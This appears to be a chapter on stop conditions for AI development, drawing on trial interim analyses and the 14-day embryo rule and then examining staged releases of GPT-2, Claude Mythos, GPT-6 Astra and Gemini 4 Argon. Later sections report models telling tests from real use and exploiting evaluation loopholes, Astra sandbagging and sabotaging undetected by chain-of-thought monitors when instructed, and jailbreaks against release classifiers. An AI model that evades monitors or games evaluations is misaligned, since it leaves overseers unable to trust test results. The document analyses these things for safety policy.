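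A trial can plan interim analyses in advance without needing many more patients. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the plan for a French trial of when to start dialysis in intensive care, scheduled analyses after 90, 180 and 270 deaths. The difference between the strategies had to be significant at the 0.15 percent, 1.81 percent and 4.37 percent levels respectively. The two interim analyses raised the number of patients needed from 546 to 560. Because the plan scheduled analyses by deaths rather than months, slow recruitment could not lead to an analysis when there were few deaths to analyse.

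A stop condition should also guarantee that the work eventually ends. Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential test, which manufacturers used for quality control during the Second World War, continues until the evidence clearly favours one of two hypotheses. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that doctors rarely adopted the test because a trial may never reach a decision if the true effect lies between the two hypotheses.

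### Who reads the results

The investigators want their treatment to work, and the sponsor may have spent years paying for it. In many large trials, an outside committee, usually called a data and safety monitoring board, therefore reviews the interim results. According to SISCER, a board has three to nine members, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist, and typically meets once or twice a year. The board recommends whether to continue the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision but almost always accepts the recommendation.

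The boundary doesn't bind the board either. Ciolino and colleagues argue that a board should treat it as a guideline, because it covers one outcome while the members can also see side effects, missing data and results from elsewhere. One of their examples is a trial of intensive glucose control in stroke patients, which had planned to enrol 1,400 people and to check four times for futility, meaning that there was no longer a realistic chance of finding a benefit. The board could have overruled the futility boundary. The trial stopped after the fourth check, with 1,151 patients enrolled. About 21 percent of patients in each group had recovered well.

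A Brazilian trial of a procedure to remove clots from stroke patients' brains stopped much earlier, for the opposite reason. At the first planned interim analysis, when a quarter of the 690 intended patients had completed follow-up, the result crossed the boundary in the procedure's favour. The board and the trial's steering committee recommended stopping, and the investigators ended enrolment. The estimated benefit hardly changed when they analysed everyone who had joined by then.

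This arrangement is formally similar to that of an AI company whose chief executive can override an advisory group, but in a trial everyone knows what the boundary was, and the people who recommend an exception have nothing to gain from it. The exception is also likely to become public, because *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends that trial reports explain their interim analyses and stopping rules.

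### What carries over to AI evaluation

Under the stricter policy of Larkfield, the invented AI developer, training halts if a model breaks into three or more of the twenty simulated networks in the outside institute's fortnightly test. A model with a 5 percent chance of breaking into any one network is too weak to worry about, but it will still break into three or more in about 7.5 percent of tests. If the institute uses new networks each time, the chance of at least one needless halt over six tests is 38 percent.

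A dangerous model with a 20 percent chance per network would stay below three in about 21 percent of tests. If Larkfield's managers could demand retests until they got a result they liked, and count only that one, this model would have a 68 percent chance of passing within five attempts.

In a drug trial, the people in a hurry want a positive result, so statisticians make positive results harder to obtain. An AI developer in a hurry wants a negative result, so a safety framework should make negative results harder to obtain. Copying the O'Brien-Fleming boundary unchanged would instead make it harder to find that a model is dangerous, which guards against false alarms, the less serious mistake. Larkfield should borrow medicine's practice of fixing the number of tests beforehand and counting all of them.

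The mathematics of trial boundaries transfers to AI less well than the discipline of setting them in advance. The boundaries rely on each look adding data about the same treatment, but a model in training changes every fortnight, so a low score in March is weak evidence about April. Trial patients are also supposed to resemble the people doctors will later treat, but nobody knows how closely twenty simulated networks resemble real ones. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

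AI developers could copy the independent board without solving any of these problems, but few have made much progress toward doing so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, scored the published policies of twelve developers from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. Seven scored 10 percent or less on saying how often they would test. Anthropic scored 100 percent on that criterion because its policy scheduled tests both by elapsed time and by growth in the computing power behind a model.

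### Fourteen days

Embryologists have a stop condition that needs no statistics. After the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, governments had to decide what researchers could do with human embryos in laboratories. In 1979 a US advisory board proposed a limit of 14 days after fertilisation, and in 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit.

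At about this age the primitive streak appears, a faint line of cells that marks where the body's head-to-tail axis will form. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so some people argue that it is not yet an individual. It also has no nervous system, so it cannot feel anything. Even so, day 14 is not a natural boundary. The Warnock committee acknowledged that development is continuous and has no single stage after which research becomes wrong, but it thought the public needed a precise decision. Other bodies had suggested different limits, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists preferred 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form.

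Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 limits how long researchers can keep an embryo by both a structure and a date. No licence may allow a researcher to keep an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared, and the law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, even if the embryo is developing slowly. The streak relates to what people care about, but recognising it takes an expert with a microscope, who might be the person who wants to continue. Anyone with the laboratory's records can count the days.

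According to Hyun, Wilkerson and Johnston's *Revisit the 14-day rule* (2016), at least twelve countries had written the limit into law. In Britain a researcher who keeps an embryo without a licence commits a crime. In the United States and China the limit was a guideline. Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos but had not prohibited the research itself, so US scientists followed the limit because of professional guidelines and their institutions' ethics committees.

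### When embryo culture caught up with the limit

For more than thirty years after Warnock's report, the 14-day limit stopped almost no experiments, because human embryos usually died in the laboratory after about a week. The longest anyone had kept one alive was nine days. In May 2016, teams at Rockefeller University and the University of Cambridge reported growing embryos for 12 to 13 days. They ended the experiments then because of the limit.

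In an article published at the same time, Hyun and his co-authors argued that the limit had always been a tool of public policy, which gave scientists room to work while respecting people who objected. It had never marked the point at which an embryo acquires moral status, they argued, so society could reconsider it as circumstances changed. Critics of this reasoning found the timing suspicious, because scientists had accepted the limit until they were able to reach it, then immediately wanted to discuss it.

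Until 2021 the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which scientists and institutions in many countries follow, listed culturing human embryos beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak among prohibited activities. In May 2021, before the laws changed, the society removed it from that list without setting a new maximum. It asked national academies, funders and regulators to hold public discussions before longer culture was considered. If a country's public broadly supported longer culture and its law allowed it, a specialised committee could then consider individual proposals, and researchers would have to use as few embryos as possible.

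The new condition requires several judgements, including whether the public "broadly" supports something, whereas a technician could check the old one. The change did not override national laws, so British scientists still had to stop at 14 days. But in countries where only the guidelines had set the limit, scientists no longer had a fixed day on which to stop.

Later proposals have returned to a count of days. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended 28 days in October 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator backed the same figure in November 2024. Both changes would need legislation. The argument for 28 days is partly practical. Many miscarriages and some birth defects begin in the third and fourth weeks, when researchers can rarely obtain tissue. After that, they can study tissue from terminated pregnancies, so they have less need to grow embryos. This reasoning should make 28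 days easier to defend than a number chosen only because it is double the old one.

Meanwhile, scientists found a way to study the same period without an embryo. In 2023 several teams used stem cells to build structures that resemble a human embryo at around day 14. Many laws count the time limit from fertilisation, so it did not apply to these structures. Genentech had similarly avoided the recombinant DNA guidelines by using an artificial gene, which the guidelines did not cover. If a limit defines what it covers by how people make it, such as by fertilising an egg or training a model above a certain size, people can avoid the limit by making something similar another way.

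The years before 2016 are poor evidence that scientists will respect a limit, because the 14-day limit on growing human embryos did not yet restrict any work they were able to do. Since then it has been tested only mildly. Two teams discarded embryos that might have survived another day or two, but they still got papers in leading journals. There is no known case of a researcher going past day 14. Yet the main international guidelines dropped the limit within five years of it first restricting research. The law has been more stable, perhaps because scientists cannot change it themselves. Anyone judging a new AI threshold should likewise ask whether any model has come close to it yet.

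### From the wording of a threshold to a decision

AI developers have no stop condition as simple as the 14-day limit on embryo research. A developer has to turn a worry about harm into a description of an ability, find a test for that ability, choose a score on the test, and have someone decide what must happen when a model reaches that score. A mistake at any of these steps can disconnect the stop condition from the harm it was meant to prevent.

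Wording a stop condition is often the first difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that eight of twelve developers scored 10 percent or less on stating their thresholds as numbers. Google DeepMind's second framework described a model that could speed up AI research substantially, for instance to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The third compared progress with "historical rates" without specifying which years.

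A numerical threshold can also be met too late to be a useful warning. One indicator for OpenAI's most serious threshold for AI research is a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace "for several months". An outsider could roughly check whether this had happened, but only after several months of extremely fast progress, when the company might already have much more capable models. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which would give earlier warning but is much harder to recognise.

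An evaluation tests a substitute for the capability that the threshold describes. No company will let a model attack a real power station to find out whether it can, so testers use hacking contests and simulated networks. They also have to give the model suitable tools, enough time and good instructions to get its best performance, since an attacker will do the same. A low score from a half-hearted test is little evidence that the model lacks the capability. SaferAI rated developers on whether they justified that their testing methods would match what an attacker could do. OpenAI scored 90 percent and five developers scored zero.

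A safety margin allows for what the test misses and for how much an ability can grow between tests. A developer can calculate the second part if it has a rough idea of the growth rate. If the ability doubles every *d* months, and *T* months can pass between one test and the halt that follows the next, it can grow by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) before anyone acts. Suppose a limit is meant to stop a model from carrying out hacking tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a developer that tests every three months should act once the model can manage tasks of about six hours, while one that tests every two weeks can wait until about nine. Both figures need to be lower to allow for errors in the test. Testing more often therefore lets a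 developer go closer to the limit, which gives it a commercial reason to pay for the tests.

The safeguards that allow a developer to continue also need a measurable standard. For example, a developer could require that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous help succeed. SaferAI's researchers found no developer with such a standard. A company can therefore cross a well-defined threshold and still be completely free to decide what to do next.

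### When the test runs out of range

Researchers call a test of AI models saturated once a model solves nearly all its tasks. The test then can't distinguish between higher levels of ability, just as a thermometer that ends at 40 degrees can't show whether a patient's temperature is 41 or 43.

METR, the evaluation nonprofit, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would take. Testers run the model on tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to its successes and failures. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, but in March METR corrected a modelling choice that had inflated recent figures by up to a fifth. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of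 Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

The warning follows from the method, because testers need to see a model fail enough tasks to estimate the length at which it fails half the time. If there are few very long tasks, the estimate depends mostly on the shape of the curve the researchers assumed. A figure of 30 hours could then be much too high or much too low.

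If a developer had promised to halt training at a time horizon of 40 hours, nobody could say how close its models were to that limit as they went from 16 hours to 40. With a doubling time of four months, that would take a little over five months. Longer tasks would help, but somebody has to design them and pay skilled people to complete them to establish how long each one takes. Replacing a test of two-hour tasks with one of two-week tasks is a large project, and models may improve in the meantime.

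The stop condition should therefore state what happens when a model scores near the test's maximum. One option is to treat such a score as crossing the threshold until a harder test exists. This would sometimes stop a harmless model, but the developer could prevent that by building the harder test early. Without a rule for this case, a developer whose test has become useless can truthfully report that no test has shown the model to be over the threshold.

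### Showing that a model is dangerous, or that it is not

A developer can promise to act if the evidence shows that a model is dangerous, or to act unless the evidence shows that it is safe. Both promises lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but when it is unclear, only the second requires the developer to act.

The second is hard to satisfy. If a model fails to break into any of Larkfield's twenty networks, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, the testers would need about 300 networks and no successes. A developer that has to prove safety therefore has a reason to build large and difficult tests, while one that only has to act on proof of danger has a commercial reason to keep them small.

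Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In July 2025 the company treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risk, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice make such weapons. It took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it launched as High in cybersecurity (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026).

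A developer gives up fairly little by taking precautions at this level, because it can add filters and monitoring and still sell the model. OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, the company said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical in cybersecurity, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level, and it began a restricted release two days later.

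OpenAI thus took some costly steps while the evidence was still incomplete, as it would have had to do under a promise to act unless a model is shown to be safe. But nothing obliged it to do so. If the framework had required OpenAI to treat a model as Critical whenever it could not rule this out, outsiders would have known on 7 August which duties applied. Instead, OpenAI could decide which work to stop and which to continue.

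Anthropic draws a different line in chemistry and biology, between known and novel weapons. One threshold is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of weapons. Another, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past disasters. The distinction matters because a novice following a known recipe needs different help from an expert team trying to invent a new weapon, and a model might be able to provide only one of the two.

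Anthropic has generally been cautious about known weapons. In May 2025 it put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model could help with such weapons, although it had not concluded that the model could. The judgement is harder for novel weapons. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes how it tested the two models, said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

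These statements are compatible, since a model might save an expert team months of work on a known pathogen without helping it design a new one. But the conclusion depends heavily on the word "novel", and it is very difficult to test whether a model can help create a novel weapon, because nobody can safely build the model's design to see whether it works. Evaluators have to rely on experts' opinions of the model's ideas, and those experts may disagree about how much of the work the model has done. Reserving the strictest response for the worst weapons is sensible, but it makes that response depend on the least reliable measurement, so a wide safety margin would be more useful here than anywhere else.

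### How firmly twelve developers promised to halt

A threshold has little effect if nobody has to act when it is crossed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes among its criteria whether a developer has a clear policy to pause development for as long as its safeguards are inadequate, and the scores were low.

| Score | Developers |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
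| 25% | Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
| 0% | Cohere |

The four leaders lost marks for different reasons. OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical level but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already on sale. Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models but used weaker language about models already in use, mentioning withdrawal as a last resort. Meta would stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a similar model from another company could remove the obligation. xAI said that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

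It is hard to see why xAI's clause gets the same score as OpenAI's, since the word "may" commits xAI to nothing. This is partly because the scale has no step between 25 and 50 percent. The researchers acknowledge that reasonable people could score a passage differently, so they publish the quotations and reasoning behind each score. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

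The scores measure what the documents promise, and a company might act more or less cautiously than its policy when a test goes badly. The scores are also out of date for Anthropic, because the researchers assessed its policy of May 2025, and the version that replaced it in February 2026 dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Even so, no developer scored above 50 percent on this criterion, so a company that wanted to write a firm commitment to halt had no existing one to copy.

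The law may discourage companies from writing a stop condition. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A violation would be much easier to prove if the company had promised to stop training within 24 hours of a particular score than if it had said only that it may consider a pause.

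## Releasing a model in stages

A developer that will not promise to halt work on a dangerous model can still control who uses it by releasing it in stages. This costs less than a halt because the developer can sell the model, or some of its abilities, while working on the rest. The early stages can also reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, since customers try things the developer's staff never thought of.

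### What a developer has to decide

The developer first chooses who gets early access. If a model is good at hacking, the obvious candidates are the people who maintain important software, because they can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar tool. For some other dangers, such as a model that writes convincing lies, no group can use early access to protect the public in advance, so it is mainly useful to researchers who want to know how bad the problem is.

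The developer next decides what each group receives. It can withhold its strongest model and release a weaker one, or it can give everyone the same underlying model but add classifiers to the public version. Classifiers are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and stop the model from answering them. This second option gives ordinary customers the model's other capabilities much sooner, but the public's safety then depends on whether users can trick the classifiers. Such a trick is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests.

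During each stage, the developer watches for jailbreaks, misuse and harmful behaviour by the model. This requires keeping records, because an attacker may split an attack into many requests that each look harmless.

The developer should also decide what it must see before opening the next stage, such as 1,000 hours of outside testing without a universal jailbreak. If the developer sets only a date, staged release is a delay that helps only if somebody uses the time well. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. A stage lasting a few days can reveal overloaded servers, but it is too short for this research.

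The last question is whether the developer could reverse the step if something went wrong, which depends mostly on where the model runs.

### Why a developer cannot recall published weights

When people use a model through a developer's servers, the developer keeps the weights, so it can add a filter overnight, close one customer's account or switch the model off for everybody. But it can't take back the answers it has already sent, and one of those might be a working attack on a bank's software.

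Anyone who downloads published weights can run them on their own computers. If the developer removes the weights from its website, the existing copies still work and their owners can pass them on. The owners can also train the model further so that it answers requests it used to refuse. The developer has no record of what they do, so it may not find out that releasing the weights was a mistake.

Solaiman arranges the options from closed to open. The last column of this table follows from where the weights are.

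| Option | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most a description | DeepMind's Gopher | Nothing to withdraw |
| Gradual or staged | More at each step | GPT-2 | Depends on the steps already taken |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Midjourney | Yes |
| Programming interface | A way to build the model into their own software | GPT-3 | Yes |
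| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT | No |
| Fully open | The weights, the code and details of the training data | BLOOM | No |

In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. A developer that wants a stage to last must therefore control official access and also protect the weights from theft and from its own early users.

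Solaiman describes a trade-off between closed and open release. A closed system gives its owner more control over misuse, but it concentrates power in that company and lets far fewer people study and correct the system. Developers have argued since at least 2019 about how open a release should be.

### GPT-2, 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but at first released only the smallest of four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse on social media, as its researchers explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It released the weights of all four versions over nine months. A version's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights.

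| Date in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| 3 May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI could not reverse any of these steps. The plan depended on the smaller models being worse at writing, which would let researchers study a milder form of the problem before the full one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey by Stanford researchers, describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

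Between stages, OpenAI shared the larger models with four research groups. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's news stories. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined whether extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. A group at the University of Oregon studied bias, and one at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after someone retrained the model on other material.

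The Cornell results were probably the most useful for deciding when to release. On a ten-point scale, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Most of the increase came between the two smaller versions, so once the 774-million version was public, OpenAI protected readers very little by holding back the full model.

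In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said that he had reproduced OpenAI's full model and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a model of the same size. They estimated that anyone could train it with about $50,000 of computing time, and argued that because replication was so easy, publishing the model would help researchers trying to detect machine-written text. OpenAI withheld its largest model for nearly nine months, but a model of that size was public after about six.

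Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention, and some academics objected that they could not check claims about a model they weren't allowed to use. Defenders saw the decision as a chance to practice, with little to lose, for models that really would be dangerous. OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse" by the time it published the two larger versions. This evidence is ambiguous, because there would be little misuse either if the model was fairly harmless or if the caution was working. But no large disinformation campaign using GPT-2 came to light even after November, when anyone could download the full model, so the critics were probably right about this model.

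The defenders have a better case about the procedure. The delay did little harm, and it gave people time for research that they would otherwise have done after the release or not at all. The procedure's main weakness was that OpenAI did not say in February what finding would persuade it to publish the next version, or to stop. In November it cited low misuse, beneficial uses and what it had learned from its partners. These are reasonable considerations, but nobody could have used them to predict the decision.

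### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Seven years later, Anthropic restricted a model whose danger was much easier to demonstrate. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

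Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use. It did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It would first try new safeguards on a less dangerous model. Anthropic did not set a date for the wider release, specify a test result that would permit it or name an outside judge. It did promise a public report on the project within 90 days, by 6 July.

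On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also said that it had "yet to develop" safeguards strong enough for general access and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had them either. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to everyone, saying that the safeguards "are now robust enough for a general release".

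Anthropic can hardly have built those safeguards in a week. It later said testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them in the weeks before the launch, so it must already have been testing them when it wrote that they did not exist. Perhaps the company was still waiting for results, or perhaps the earlier post was written with a higher standard in mind. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic had never said what result would be good enough.

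When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, an older and weaker model answered instead. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Outside hackers working for rewards found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days so it could look for attacks spread over many requests.

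On the same day, Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The general release ended the restriction on the model's ordinary skills after nine weeks but kept hacking restricted, as long as the classifiers worked.

Within three days, the US government had in effect overruled Anthropic's judgement of its safeguards. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic switched both off for all customers to be sure of complying, and objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, but said that the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored access worldwide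 after the government relaxed the controls. The government could not have cut off access to a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

Anthropic's condition seems to have influenced the release more than any schedule did. Anthropic had not announced a launch date, and it made Fable 5 worse for biologists and chemists by sending most of their questions to the older model. But the company said its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could", and it alone decided that the condition had been met. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had gone from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. The only dated steps in Anthropic's June announcement concerned computing capacity. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, and would then pay for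 each use until Anthropic had enough capacity.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra mainly by function. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it had delayed parts of the release while it strengthened its protections, which it now believed "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". A small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity functions first, followed by more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's access programme for security work.

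OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days". Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explained that the public version could do defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but that OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in.

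OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers in case it did not. In one set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be lower, because the classifiers might still block the answer and OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk.

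The company also watches Astra itself. Automated monitors read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found fewer signs of misbehaviour when nobody had told the model to misbehave. In a simulation of 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. But this comparison also relied on monitoring, so better concealment could account for part of the improvement.

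OpenAI delayed Astra until its own staff judged that the safeguards met the company's condition for release. Ordinary paying customers then got access on a schedule, a few days after the Daybreak organisations, and that gap was too short for much research. OpenAI said it would later expand access to the advanced cyber functions but did not specify a date or a result that would justify the expansion. It did show that it was willing to stop at an earlier stage when it later shelved the planned public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

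### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and released it first to selected cybersecurity partners in its Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the aim as giving defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services early access before new threats arrive. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vetted each organisation, allowed only approved teams to use the model and barred partners from sharing their access. Google said paying software developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan would get access next, but gave no date.

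The wider release came on 13 October, less than two weeks later. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reported that Google had continued testing Argon during the restricted stage. The company said it had checked for malicious use, misalignment and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. At the same time, Google announced it would open Fairwind to hundreds more partners. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reported that these partners get a version without the cyber guardrails that limit everyone else.

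Google did not publish a result that Argon had to achieve before the wider release, so it's impossible to say whether good test results or commercial plans determined the date. Google was under strong commercial pressure because it had cancelled its previous flagship model in September after months of delays and was trying to regain ground from OpenAI and Anthropic. Twelve or thirteen days is enough to fix a fault that early users find, but hardly enough to repair much of the world's software, so almost all of the value for defenders depends on the guardrails in the public version.

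### How much time defenders get

Defenders have an advantage only until attackers can use the same ability. Attackers could get it from the original developer, when it lifts its restrictions or somebody defeats them, or from another developer that has caught up and lacks effective safeguards. If *S* is the length of the restricted stage and *L* is the follower lag, defenders' head start is at most the smaller of the two:

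head start ≤ min(*S*, *L*)

Suppose that Larkfield gives defenders a powerful hacking model on 1 January and keeps its dangerous functions from everyone else. This table gives the longest head start that defenders could have, in months:

| Length of Larkfield's restriction | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 2 |
| 6 months | 4 | 6 |
| 12 months | 4 | 7 |

If Larkfield's rivals are four months behind, extending its restriction from six months to twelve gains nothing for defenders. If Larkfield lifts the restriction after two months, it ends the defenders' head start at that point, however slow its rivals are.

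Defenders also need time to fix the flaws they find. If they take three months to find a flaw, confirm it, write a repair and get customers to install it, a four-month head start is long enough, but a two-month one leaves customers exposed for a month. Anthropic said in June that confirming, disclosing and repairing flaws was now the slow part of this work, rather than finding them. Larkfield could therefore help more by paying for repairs than by giving defenders a slightly better model.

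Organisations that join late have less time before a comparable model becomes freely available. If such a model had matched Mythos Preview on 7 August, four months after its announcement, the first partners would have had 122 days and those announced on 2 June at most 66. If it had taken seven months, the first partners would have had 214 days and the later ones at most 158.

These two lags come from estimates for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025. AISI warned that the narrower gap leaves defenders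 less time to prepare, The Decoder reported.

Epoch's figure comes from an index that combines results from many kinds of tests, so it measures general ability. A model can be better or worse at hacking than its general score suggests. The figure is also an average, whereas defenders need to know how soon the first dangerous model will arrive. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a separate finding for cyber ability, a lag of six to seven months, which is at the upper end of AISI's range.

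AISI measured the relevant ability directly, but its estimate covers two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on selected tasks and simulated networks. Other tests can give a different impression. AISI and its US counterpart also tested a third open-weight model, Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that it did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at developing exploits. A model may therefore be close behind on common hacking tasks and still be unable to do the hardest ones. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive work, so the lag is probably potential victims' only protection against what the model can do.

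None of these estimates covers theft, which could reduce the lag to days, or a closed rival with weak safeguards. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months and might release them without adequate protection. Estimates based on earlier models may also be too short for an unusually large advance, which could take followers longer to match. A developer planning repairs should still work from about four months. If it assumes seven and the true lag is four, customers could be exposed for three months, while assuming too short a lag only means that defenders finish early.

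### Should large firms get the model first?

The first users of these models were mostly large organisations. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase were launch partners for Mythos Preview. Google draws some of its Fairwind partners from its own cloud customers, according to its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Critics of staged release can reasonably object that such firms protect their own products first and learn to work with a stronger model while smaller competitors wait. A developer could also use safety to justify favouring its best customers.

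The reply is that defenders need time before attackers get the same tool, and that a few organisations maintain software that almost everyone uses. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video tool built into countless other programs. When its maintainers repair a flaw, people who have never heard of FFmpeg are safer after their next update. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. If a developer released the model to everyone at once, attackers could start exploiting flaws immediately, while defenders would still have to repair them and distribute the repairs. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted the need for restriction on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

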